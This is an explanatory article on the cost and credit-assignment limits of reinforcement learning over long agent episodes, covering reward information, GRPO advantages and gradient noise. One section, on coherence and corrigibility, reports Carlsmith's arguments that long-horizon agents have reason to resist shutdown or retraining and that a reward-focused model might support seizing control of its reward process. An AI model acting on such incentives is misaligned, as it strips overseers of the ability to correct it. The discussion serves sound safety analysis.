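# Credit assignment and cost limits on reinforcement learning over very long episodes

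## Episodes, horizons and why their length matters for coherence

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward, and a training rule then adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers use it to turn language models, which are programs that write text, into agents that work through a task by taking actions such as running commands and editing files, choosing each action based on the results of earlier ones. An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt, from the first input to the final reward. For today's agents, an episode can run to hundreds of actions and several hours.

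Longer episodes make reinforcement learning harder and more expensive. When a score arrives only after hundreds of actions, it is hard to tell which of them earned it, and each attempt takes more computing and time before the program can learn from it. These limits also bear on whether people will be able to control AI systems. If training rewards an agent only for what it achieves in an hour or so, the agent may never learn to pursue anything for longer. Some alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI systems do what their makers intend) find this reassuring, while others expect the limits not to last.

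### How an agent learns from an episode

Suppose an agent has to fix a fault in a piece of software. It starts with a written description of the fault and a working copy of the code. It reads files, runs commands, edits the code and tries out its changes. After 200 tool calls (requests to run a command, or to open or change a file), it stops and submits a patch, which tests then score once. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) train agents this way in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*. The score is 1 if the patch passes every required test, both those that the fault caused to fail and those that check for new damage, and 0 otherwise. A single score at the end is called an outcome reward. A process reward would score steps along the way, before the outcome is known, but this agent gets none.

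Training changes the policy, written π, which maps what the agent has in front of it to the probabilities of what it does next. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for a software agent. At each turn, the policy produces a message with some reasoning and one or more tool calls. The environment (the code and the machine it sits on) carries out the calls and returns their output. The surrounding software then adds the message and the output to the agent's context, the text on which the next message depends. When the agent stops, a verifier returns a reward of 0 or 1.

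The basic rule for learning from that reward is the policy gradient. For every token y_t that the agent wrote, one computes the direction in which to move the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make that token more likely in its context c_t. One multiplies this direction by the advantage A, which is how much better the attempt went than a baseline expectation, and adds up over the episode:

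g = Σ_t A · ∇ log π(y_t | c_t)

The weights then move a small step along g. This makes the agent's actions more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Command output and file contents are in the context but not in the sum, because the agent did not write them.

A popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes the baseline expectation from other attempts at the same task. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the developers sample several independent attempts at each fault, test the patches and compare the final rewards within the group. In the usual form, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts, and two pass and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing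 attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Every token in a passing attempt gets the same +1.73, even if the agent wasted thirty tool calls on the wrong file.

Another method trains a critic, a second model that predicts the eventual reward from the current state. If the critic's prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.6 when the agent finds the faulty function, the 0.3 increase can serve as that step's advantage, while wasted calls get no credit. This only helps if the predictions are good. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in an episode caused its outcome. *SWE-MILE* (2026) says this is hard for software agents because a single reward for the final patch makes it difficult to identify useful steps in a failed attempt or redundant steps in a successful one.

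### Four measures of length

There are four common ways to say how long the 200-call repair is, and they give very different answers.

Measured in steps, the episode is 200 tool calls long, but the number of steps depends on what counts as a step and which model does the task. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, recorded about 4,300 of their own everyday sessions with two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and counted roughly 1.2 tool calls per turn, meaning one run of the model. At that rate, 200 calls take about 165 turns. Liu and colleagues gave several models the same 113 programming tasks. The open model Qwen3.8-27B averaged about 148 steps per attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna about 53.

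The repair's length in tokens depends on which tokens one counts. At the average rates in the TraceLab sessions, an agent writes about 430 tokens per tool call, or about 86,000 over the whole repair, and the policy gradient acts on these tokens. The context grows faster because it also includes files and command output. It gains about 1,800 tokens a turn and reaches roughly 300,000 by the end. That is more than some models can fit in their context window, the most text a model can process at once, so their agents need compaction, which replaces the long history with a summary, to continue. The model also rereads its whole context at every turn, mostly from a stored copy, which takes little compute. Including all that rereading, the repair comes to about 25 million tokens.

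Clock time is the time that passes while the episode runs. The agents in these sessions worked for an average of 23 seconds per tool call, and at that rate the repair takes about 77 minutes. Zhu and colleagues found that calls of more than a minute made up 4 per cent of tool calls but 85 per cent of the time spent on them, so a few slow builds can determine how long an episode lasts. Clock time can also overstate how long an agent in use spends working. The average session stayed open for 8.2 hours, but the agent worked for only about 40 minutes of that and spent nearly all the rest waiting for the human.

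Skilled-human time, the fourth measure, is how long a competent person would need for the same task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, regularly updates a page called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which gives for each model the task length, in expert time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. These figures measure difficulty, though people often read them as running times. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. If the fault in the example would take a skilled programmer 16 hours to fix, the agent that fixes it in 200 calls still finishes its episode in 77 minutes.

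In a note by a lead author on its original study, METR (2026) describes time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI system can replace. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. In a long task, later work depends on earlier work, as when debugging a system where each repair exposes a new fault. An agent can therefore run for a very long time, in tokens or on the clock, without doing a long task.

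For some tasks, the reward takes a long time to arrive however fast the agent works. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a developer who wants a model to maximise a company's profit over a year. The direct way to train it is to let the model act, wait a year, reward it according to the profit, and repeat this many times, but Carlsmith says "there isn't enough time" to do this.

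A simulation can avoid the wait. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business by ordering stock and setting prices. Each action moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, unless the agent chooses to skip to the next morning. A run of up to 2,000 messages could cover more than 200 simulated days in five to ten real hours. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor that covers a full simulated year and scores the agent by its final bank balance. Most runs of the original used about 25 million tokens, about as many as the software repair, including its rereading, although a vending run has around ten times as many steps and takes several times as long in real time. However, the reward depends on simulated customers and suppliers, who may not behave as real ones do.

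### Training, credit and deployment horizons

The training horizon is the length of the episodes used in training, and the deployment horizon is the length of the runs or tasks that people give the agent in use. The two can be meaningfully compared only if they are in the same unit. For example, a developer might train an agent on 77-minute episodes and then give it "16-hour tasks". If 16 hours is how long the tasks would take a person, and the agent finishes them in 77 minutes, its runs in use are the same length as its training episodes.

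The credit horizon is the span over which a reward changes how earlier actions are reinforced, and it can be much shorter than the episode. Training methods with a critic often have a setting λ, between 0 and 1, that determines how much of the final reward passes directly back to earlier tokens. According to *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), the reward at the last token T is multiplied by λ^(T−t) when it reaches token t. With λ at 0.999, the factor is 0.37 at a distance of 1,000 tokens and under 0.01 at 5,000. In the repair example, the test result would directly reinforce little more than the last dozen of the 200 tool calls. Earlier calls can still earn credit through changes in the critic's predictions. *TPPO* (2026) shows that a smaller λ gives more weight to nearby changes in those predictions, which makes training depend heavily on the critic. The reward does not fade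 at all when λ is exactly 1, or in the GRPO example, where the credit horizon is the full episode even though the credit is spread without distinguishing between actions.

Carlsmith draws a related distinction between two meanings of "episode". His "intuitive episode" is a natural-seeming unit chosen by the developers, with a reward at its end, such as a game of chess, a conversation with a user, or the repair from fault report to final tests. His "incentivized episode" is the span after an action within which training puts direct pressure on the model to care about consequences. This span covers only those consequences of the action that influence the training updates. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode cannot be longer than six months, and it may be far shorter.

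The period that developers call an episode may differ from the incentivized episode, the span over which training actually pushes the agent to maximize reward. Carlsmith imagines an agent that can each day either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, where the developers treat each day as an episode. Under a plain policy gradient, training seems to favour taking, even though an agent that always gives collects more over the whole of training. Taking adds 1 to the day's score whether or not the day began with a gift, and the update doesn't reinforce the earlier behaviour that led to the gift. Carlsmith reports 2020 experiments by Krueger and colleagues that support this for simple agents. But in the same experiments, Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, learned under some settings to give almost 90 per cent of the time,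 although it ignored later days' rewards by design. The day was therefore not the incentivized episode for those agents. Carlsmith calls his own grasp of the theory "too-hazy" and wants people to examine each training process in detail, and to run experiments, before they assume they know which span it incentivizes.

In software training, Liufu and colleagues restore the code to its original state after a patch fails, then let the agent try again with the failed patch and the test feedback in its context. If success on the second attempt also rewarded the first, training would favour first attempts that set up good second ones, and the incentivized episode would span both attempts. They prevent this by keeping each attempt's reward separate.

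### Coherence, corrigibility and the short-episode argument

Coherence is the degree to which an agent's actions over a given span serve one stable set of goals. The span matters because an agent can be coherent during one repair without anything connecting that repair to the next. Backlund and Petersson use the word somewhat differently, to mean the ability to keep performing a task over a long time. The two senses overlap, because an agent that forgets what it has ordered cannot serve any goal for long. In one vending run, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that orders still in transit had been delivered, declared the business closed, and then tried to contact the FBI about the $2 daily fee. But an agent could have this ability without a lasting goal if it ran the business competently for a year because it was instructed to each morning.

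Stable goals, one form of coherence, matter for corrigibility, which is an AI system's readiness to let people stop, correct or change it. An agent that steadily pursues a result a year away is less likely to get it if somebody shuts it down or retrains it next week, so it has a reason to avoid both. An agent whose goals end with its current task has much less reason to. The difference is one of degree. Carlsmith points out that a model that cares only about its reward on a month-long episode would already have an incentive to support attempts to seize control of the reward process, as long as they increased its reward within the month. An agent with such an incentive may still not act on it, because it may lack the means or its goals may include accepting correction.

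The comfort that some people draw from short training episodes has no settled name, and "the short-episode argument" will do. It has four premises:

1. Difficulty and cost keep training horizons short. The longer the episode, the less each reward teaches and the more each attempt costs, so developers go on training with short ones.
2. Deployment horizons are much longer. In the same units, people give agents runs and tasks that go on well past the length of anything in training.
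3. Training selects for coherence only within the span it rewards. An agent that drops its goals once the incentivized episode is over loses no reward by doing so.
4. Coherence learned within that span does not extend far beyond it. An agent that holds to one aim through 200 tool calls will not, on that account, hold to one through months of work.

If all four are true, agents can work for long stretches without pursuing long-term goals, and so without the reason to resist correction that such goals give them. The third premise concerns what the updates depend on, and the fourth concerns what the model learns. Carlsmith gives an example in which the third is true and the fourth is false. Suppose a developer trains a model to collect as many gold coins as it can within ten minutes, and the model acquires the goal of collecting gold coins over all time. It might earn just as much reward as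 a model that cared only about the ten minutes. No update would have depended on anything after the tenth minute, but the model would still have learned a long-term goal.

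## How little a single end-of-episode reward tells the learner

The argument for short episodes starts from the claim that longer episodes teach the learner less for the resources they use, and part of the case for that claim is arithmetic. In the software repair, the agent wrote about 86,000 tokens and then received a 0 or a 1. A pass-or-fail score can carry at most one bit of information, however long the agent worked. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

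### The information in a pass or a fail

A score teaches less the easier it was to predict. If an agent passes with probability p, learning that it passed gives −log₂ p bits, and learning that it failed gives −log₂(1−p) bits. The average over many attempts is the entropy of the reward:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

A pass/fail score carries an average of 1 bit of information when the pass rate is 0.5, about 0.47 bits at 0.1, about 0.08 at 0.01 and about 0.011 at 0.001. An agent that passes 99 per cent of the time gets as little information from each score, on average, as one that fails 99 per cent of the time. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, a pass carries nearly 10 bits, but each failure carries only about 0.0014.

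*STRIDE* (2026) states the limit formally. If R is the reward and Z is the set of steps the agent should have taken, the information R provides about Z cannot exceed the entropy of R, which is at most 1 bit for a pass-or-fail score. Many different mistakes also get the same score. For example, a patch that misses one rare case and a patch to the wrong file both score 0, so the learner cannot tell them apart or locate the error from the score alone.

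Researchers disagree about how much this limit matters, and *sft v rl* (2025) collects some of their exchanges. Rishabh Agarwal argues that a success with a one-in-a-million chance should change the weights more than a success with a one-in-ten chance. The first carries about 20 bits of information and the second about 3.3. GRPO, which compares attempts within a group, does this only up to a point. In a group of 16, a lone success gets an advantage of about +3.87, compared with +1 for each success when half the group passes. But a lone success gets the same +3.87 whether the agent's true pass rate is one in fifty or one in a million. Susan Zhang objects instead that the one-bit limit comes from scoring only once per episode, not from reinforcement learning in general. Scores given during the episode can carry more information if the developer has a trustworthy way to produce them.

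### One bit spread over a long episode

If the agent passes half the time, the repair yields 1 bit for 86,000 written tokens, or about 0.000012 bits per token. By contrast, every token provides feedback in pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, because the model predicts each next token of existing text and then learns what it was.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model can learn per token from pre-training and from reinforcement learning. In pre-training, a model with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens can learn at most about 16 bits from seeing the next token. This falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 once it can use the context well. Ord thinks it stays at about 3 for most of pre-training.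 In reinforcement learning, he estimates that episodes are more than 10,000 tokens long for the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1, so the reward gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents working on tasks that take a person an hour or two, he estimates more than a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. Pre-training therefore gives about 30,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning does for the reasoning models, and about 3 million times as much as it does for the agents. By the same method, the ratio for the repair is roughly 250,000 to one.

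Several of these inputs are guesses. Ord says he doesn't know how long episodes at major laboratories are, because the laboratories don't usually publish this. He based his rough figure of 10,000 tokens on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose first version used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition and whose later version used 23,000. His figure of one million comes from METR's tests of OpenAI's o3 model, which allowed about 16 million tokens per task, counting both what o3 read and what it wrote. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million of them.

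The 3 bits for pre-training are also an estimate, and Ord's check on it overstates how much a model can store. He takes GPT-4 to have about a trillion parameters, which would occupy about 30 trillion bits, and to have trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That leaves 3 bits of space per token, but a model cannot fill all that space with what it learns. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained models on random sequences, which can only be learned by memorising them, and measured how much the models stored. When all its weights were trained, a small model stored just under 4 bits per parameter. If GPT-4 were similar, it would have had room for about 0.4 bits per token, and most of the 3 bits would have been lost. Ord's gap for agents would still be about 400,000 to one, even if reinforcement learning lost no information.

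*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines Lab, estimates how much information the scores provide over a whole training run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without earlier training on worked examples, went through about 5.3 million episodes. Its scores therefore carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, and less in practice because not every problem had a 50 per cent pass rate.

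Ord's figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and either kind of training may fall short of them. A developer could raise the limit for reinforcement learning by giving marks for partial success. A 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. He also points out that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is almost always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of very little use. His calculation does not show how quickly performance rises with extra training compute, which he has estimated separately.

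### Success becomes rarer as episodes lengthen

A pass/fail reward gives at most one bit per episode, and it approaches that only when the pass rate is near one half. Longer tasks make such a pass rate harder to arrange because there are more places to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the attempt, it completes n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ. The table shows how this affects the reward and a group of 16 attempts at the same task.

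| Steps | Chance of passing | Average bits per episode | Chance that all 16 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 0.95 | 0.07% |
| 200 | 13% | 0.57 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.06 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.0007 | 99.9% |

A longer episode therefore gives the learner less information per token, both because the reward is spread over more tokens and because it is more predictable. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 cuts the information per token by a factor of more than 10,000. To keep a 50 per cent pass rate at 1,000 steps, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.93 per cent of the time.

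Real agents don't fit this model exactly. They notice and undo some mistakes, and many others, such as reading an irrelevant file, are harmless, so long tasks are easier than the table implies. But one error can also lead to others, as when an agent forms a false belief early on and acts on it for the rest of the episode. The table is more useful as a warning about how sensitive success is to small error rates than as a forecast for any particular agent.

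Demonstrations have the greatest advantage over scores when the pass rate is low. A model that sees the right answer gains −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave that answer, so it learns more when the answer seemed less likely. A score on the model's own guess provides less information as p approaches zero. If the answer is a single token to which the model gives a probability of one in 100,000, seeing it provides 16.6 bits, while a score provides 0.00018 bits on average. Scores provide more information than demonstrations only when the pass rate is above one half. At 90 per cent, a score provides 0.47 bits on average, compared with 0.15 from seeing the answer.

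Each method is ahead for half of the range of p on a linear scale, but that scale understates how much of the learning happens at low pass rates. Improvement in language models tends to follow power laws, in which each tenfold gain is about as hard as the last. A model that improves from one success in 100,000 to one in ten makes four tenfold gains, three of them below a pass rate of 1 per cent, where each score provides 0.08 bits or less. The occasional success also produces a large update among many empty ones, which makes the gradient noisy.

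### Groups in which every attempt fails

If all the attempts in a GRPO group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and so is the gradient. *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof, with one exception. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, and this penalty still contributes to the gradient, but it contains no information about the task. Papers on agents that call tools report the same problem, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls tasks where it occurs "zero-variance prompts".

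At a pass rate of p, the chance that all K attempts fail is (1−p)^K. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that, in groups of 16, about 18.5 per cent contain no success when p is 0.1, 2.8 per cent when p is 0.2, and 0.33 per cent when p is 0.3. By the same formula, the share is 85 per cent when p is 0.01 and 98 per cent when p is 0.001. For the software repair, one group with no successes would use about 1.4 million written tokens and over 20 hours of agent time, and the model would learn nothing from it about repairing software.

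An average pass rate over a set of tasks can understate how many groups contain no success. Suppose an agent passes 20 per cent of attempts on half the tasks and none on the rest, for an average of 10 per cent. About 51 per cent of its groups will contain no success, compared with 18.5 per cent if it passed 10 per cent of attempts on every task. Similarly, *COPO* (2025) reports that problems with no correct attempt make up the majority for small models. Some developers filter out groups with no success before the update, which keeps the batch full of useful examples but doesn't recover the computing used for the failed attempts.

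*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of all-fail problems during GRPO training and found a strong negative correlation with the model's relative performance (r = −0.86). This does not establish that all-fail groups hold the model back, because a weaker model fails more often and would have more of these groups and lower scores even if the groups did no harm. The direct evidence that all-fail groups teach the model nothing comes from the algebra of the GRPO update.

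A group in which every attempt fails can still be informative. If an agent fails 16 times at a task it should pass half the time, a method with a critic could learn from those failures because the critic predicted a higher reward. GRPO can't, because it computes its baseline from the current group alone, and that baseline falls to zero along with the rewards.

### How a few bits can change a model so much

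Reinforcement learning often produces large gains in language models within a few hundred updates, sometimes fewer, even though a single end-of-episode reward carries almost no information. The best explanation is that the little information it carries is about whether the agent succeeded. Pre-training provides far more information, but most of it is about predicting text, and only a little bears on whether an agent can finish a given task.

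*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes and tests this argument. When a model samples several attempts at a problem, most of the variation between them is noise, such as word choice. Features that lead to success correlate with the reward, so their effects add up over many samples, while the effects of other features tend to cancel. Supervised fine-tuning, where the model copies worked solutions, has no reward to separate the two, so the model has to learn the incidental wording along with the method.

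If that is right, reinforcement learning should need only a tiny change to the model. Morris and colleagues froze the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 new numbers, which adjusted it through fixed mathematical transformations. These numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training them with reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school-level word problems from 76 to 91 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83 per cent. Training made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass. At one bit per attempt, the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, and 208 bits were enough to hold most of the benefit.

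Some of those 15 points may have come from learning how to lay out an answer, since another team's evaluation, which Morris and colleagues also report, put the untrained model at 88 per cent on the same test. Results on harder tests are more convincing. With difficult mathematics as the training material, training just 13 numbers raised the average over six benchmarks from 40 to 50 per cent, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge and only needed a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. They also note that their evidence is limited to mathematics, and that Qwen models may have been pre-trained on similar problems. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers to do as well.

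Measurements of weight changes partly fit this picture. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed a model's weights about one-seventh as much as supervised fine-tuning did, but produced a bigger gain. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) compared the stages of training in several openly released models. Reinforcement learning moved the weights by about a thousandth of their total size, supervised fine-tuning by about 15 per cent, and a long stretch of pre-training by more than a third. Shiromani also measured how much each change altered the model's outputs compared with a random change of the same size. The pre-training stretches had about the same effect as random changes, supervised fine-tuning about 5 times as much, and reinforcement learning about 400 to 1,500 times as much.

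Two details weaken this evidence that rewards direct weight changes well. First, supervised fine-tuning also starts with a high effect per unit of change, which falls as the weights move further from their starting point. At the same small distance from the start, reinforcement learning had only 1.2 to 4.5 times the effect of supervised fine-tuning, so most of the hundredfold gap reflects how early reinforcement learning stops. Second, the measure counts any change in the model's outputs, whether or not it is an improvement.

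The upper bound rules out teaching a model a large body of facts through scores alone. If a task depends on a billion bits that the model doesn't have, 5.3 million pass-or-fail scores cannot supply them. The bound still allows a large improvement, because the size of an improvement doesn't determine how many bits are needed to specify it. Picking out the best of 1,024 ways of working that the model can already follow takes 10 bits, even if that one is vastly better than the rest. The million-to-one ratio therefore supports the short-episode argument less than it first appears to. If a model has already learned from human writing how people carry out long projects, rewards may need only to make that behaviour more likely.

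The bound also applies only to the score, not to everything that enters the update. When an attempt passes, the policy gradient makes all of its tokens more likely, including any facts in them. If an agent discovers the name of an obscure function by running a command and then uses it in a successful patch, it becomes more likely to write that name again. Far more than one bit can enter the weights this way, though the agent has to find the fact first.

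Ord offers a different hypothesis for why reinforcement learning works despite its low information, which is that it builds strong ability at the tasks it trains and contributes little elsewhere. He cites DeepMind's game-playing systems, which became superhuman at individual Atari games, though training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pre-training covered thousands of subjects that nobody had singled out, and this produced unexpected new abilities. Ord expects fewer such surprises as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training. His hypothesis is compatible with the explanation that the bits are well aimed, since bits about success at one task need not help with another.

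### What happens when the model never succeeds

Critics and defenders of reinforcement learning agree that it works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. Tan and colleagues tested what happens when it does and when it doesn't. They trained the same small adapter, a set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO. On three-digit addition, which the model could already do 77 per cent of the time, both methods reached about 94 per cent. The supervised adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples and the GRPO adapter about 57, so GRPO memorised less.

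They then planted secrets in the training data of a second task, such as a random two-digit code for a named user. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 per cent of the information in the two-digit codes, while GRPO stored none. Even when a code appeared 64 times, at most 10 of the model's 1,536 guesses at it were right, which was too few for the reward to reinforce the correct answer. The model never guessed any of the eight-digit secrets. The model was small and the tasks artificial, but the mechanism doesn't depend on either.

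A better training method may not get around this. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested four methods on finding a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one of its branches. With ten branches of ten points each, their model never succeeded. A standard group-based method learned nothing, as expected. One that encourages varied attempts also learned nothing, as did two that score intermediate steps, even though those two ran for about five times as long. On a smaller network with three branches of three points, where the model started with a success rate of about 20 per cent, all four methods learned the task.

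Two methods of scoring intermediate steps both failed. One scores a step by continuing from it several times and counting the successes, so if every continuation fails, every step scores zero. When the other method used a second, stronger model for the continuations, about half of the steps or more received a non-zero score, but the model being trained still learned nothing, and its answers often broke down into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh think the stronger model was too different from the one being trained for its scores to be a useful guide.

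Mixing in easier problems worked. When half of the training set consisted of networks with five branches of five points, the model learned to solve the large networks too, using only pass-or-fail rewards. The easier problems had to require the same skill. With only two branches, the model learned to explore two and then give up. With branches only two points long, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases, it learned to solve the easy half of the training set but still failed the hard half.

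Developers can also raise the starting success rate by training the agent on worked examples before reinforcement learning. Either way, the agent does not have to start with the longest tasks. At 99 per cent reliability per step, it would pass 61 per cent of 50-step tasks, which is close to the rate at which a score carries the most information. If training on those tasks raised its reliability to 99.9 per cent per step, and the skill carried over to longer tasks, its pass rate on 1,000-step tasks would rise from 0.004 per cent to 37 per cent before it had trained on any of them.

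## Why the gradient gets noisier as episodes lengthen

A pass/fail score provides at most one bit of information, which happens when the agent passes half the time. The policy gradient uses that score to reinforce or discourage every token the agent wrote, though most of them had little to do with the result. The effects of these tokens cancel out only over many episodes. Longer episodes contain more of them, which makes the gradient noisier.

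### How the noise grows

Training aims to raise the expected reward, E[R], which is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce. The probability p of an episode is a product of the probability of each token, given its context, and the probability of each response from the environment. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

∇E[R] = E[R · ∇ log p]

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms disappear because they don't depend on the model's weights. One episode of T tokens therefore gives the estimate

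ĝ = A · (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_T), where z_t = ∇ log π(y_t | c_t)

The advantage A, which is the reward minus a baseline, replaces R. This doesn't change the average gradient because each z_t averages to zero. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making some tokens more likely makes others less likely.

Since z_t averages to zero whatever came before it, the z's at different steps are uncorrelated, so the average squared length of their sum is the sum of their average squared lengths. If each of these is at most C, the total is at most CT. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard argument to show that the variance of the plain estimate, with R in place of A, is at most CT when the reward stays between 0 and 1 however long the episode is. If A and the individual z's also stay about the same size as episodes lengthen, the variance grows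 roughly in proportion to T. If the agent instead collects a reward at every step, the total reward can grow with T, and the bound grows with T³.

Learning depends on how large the noise is relative to the signal. Wei and colleagues measure this with the noise scale, the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the squared length of its average. It is roughly the number of episodes an update must average before signal and noise are equally large. For an unbiased method, an update from that many episodes has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. With a hundredth as many episodes, the similarity is about 0.1.

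The experiments used two simulated control tasks, Pendulum (swinging up a pole and balancing it) and HalfCheetah (making a jointed figure run). Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions, with one score at the end. In HalfCheetah, the variance of the plain estimate grew about 42-fold as episodes became 40 times longer, which is close to proportional. GRPO's noise scale at the three lengths was 144, 1,949 and 4,032 in HalfCheetah, and 13, 447 and 533 in Pendulum. In both tasks, each added action raised the noise scale far more between 5 and 25 actions than between 25 and 200.

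According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods, the gradient's variance depends on the baseline and on which episodes the policy produces as well as on episode length, so it does not follow "a universal horizon-only multiplier". *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) claims that the variance of the final return can grow exponentially with length, but this can't be true of a pass-or-fail score of 0 or 1, whose variance never exceeds ¼.

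However, the noise can grow exponentially relative to the signal if the signal shrinks. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) models a task as a set of points with prerequisites. The pass rate therefore falls exponentially with the number of prerequisites, as it did with the number of steps for the agent that was 99 per cent reliable. If longer tasks have more prerequisites, the true gradient shrinks exponentially and the noise scale grows just as fast.

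### One decisive choice or one repeated skill

Even if the pass rate is one half at every length, the amount of training needed depends on how many steps affect the outcome. Suppose a task consists of T choices, each between two equally likely options, and only one choice decides whether the agent passes. Each z is then +½ or −½, and so is the advantage. At the decisive choice, z and the advantage always have the same sign, so every episode pushes the weights by ¼ in the useful direction. The other choices don't affect the reward, so each pushes by ¼ in a random direction. Assume that all these pushes affect the same weights, since a neural network uses one set of weights at every step.

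After N episodes, the useful pushes add up to N/4, while the random ones typically add up to about √(NT)/4. For the useful total to be three times the random one, N must be about 9T. A task with 200 choices needs 1,800 episodes, or 360,000 steps. A task with 2,000 choices needs 18,000 episodes, or 36 million steps. The number of episodes grows in proportion to T and each episode takes T steps, so the total number of steps grows in proportion to T².

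Now suppose that every step uses the same skill, and the agent passes if it gets more than half of the steps right. A passing episode has more right steps than wrong ones, so its net push on that skill is in the useful direction. The average push from an episode of T steps is about 0.20√T, and its standard deviation is about 0.15√T, so both grow at the same rate. After about five episodes, the total useful push is three times the random variation in that total, whether the task has 200 steps or 2,000. The total number of steps needed therefore grows only in proportion to T.

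*From Reasoning to Agentic* gives typical episode lengths of 500 to more than 30,000 tokens when a model only reasons, and 100,000 to 1 million when an agent acts. Going from 10,000 tokens to 1 million would multiply the cost by 100 if every step used the same skill, and by 10,000 if the whole outcome depended on one choice.

In software repair, reading error messages and running the tests after each edit are repeated skills. An early guess about the cause of the fault is closer to a decisive choice, because a wrong guess can waste the remaining 190 tool calls. In the simulated vending business, restocking is a repeated skill, while paying a large deposit to a dishonest supplier could determine the result for the whole year. As training makes the routine skills reliable, a growing share of the remaining failures probably comes from a few hard decisions. If so, early progress on long tasks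 would not reliably predict the cost of later progress.

The T² estimate assumes that irrelevant choices add noise to the weights that matter. If each choice had its own weight, that noise would fall on weights with no effect on the result. A learner could then find the decisive choice by checking which of the T choices correlates with passing, and the number of episodes needed would grow only with the logarithm of T. Language models probably fall between these two cases, because they share weights across tokens but can respond differently to different contexts.

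Wei and colleagues' control tasks resemble the repeated skill, since every action calls for the same kind of control. As episodes went from 5 to 200 actions, the squared length of the true gradient grew 30-fold in Pendulum and doubled in HalfCheetah, so some of the signal added up across steps. GRPO's noise scale still rose 41-fold in Pendulum and 28-fold in HalfCheetah, which suggests that using the same skill at every step doesn't always stop the gradient from getting noisier as episodes lengthen.

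### Baselines, critics and discounting

Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise at every episode length. If the reward R is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and an agent passes 90 per cent of the time, the average of R² is 0.9 and the average of (R − 0.9)² is 0.09, so subtracting the pass rate cuts the noise about tenfold. This adds no bias and leaves the credit horizon unchanged. In Pendulum with 5-action episodes and an untrained policy, Wei and colleagues found a noise scale of about 70,000 without a baseline and 10 with GRPO, which compares attempts from the same starting position. The remaining noise still grows with episode length.

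GRPO uses one baseline for the whole episode, although the chance of success changes as the agent works. A critic can update its estimate of that chance at each step. *SocialRL* (2026) compares GRPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method with a critic, on dialogues of varying length. In its analysis, PPO's variance grows with the number of turns, and GRPO has additional variance that also grows if the baseline's average error does not fall below some minimum. The ratio of GRPO's variance to PPO's may rise or fall as the number of turns increases.

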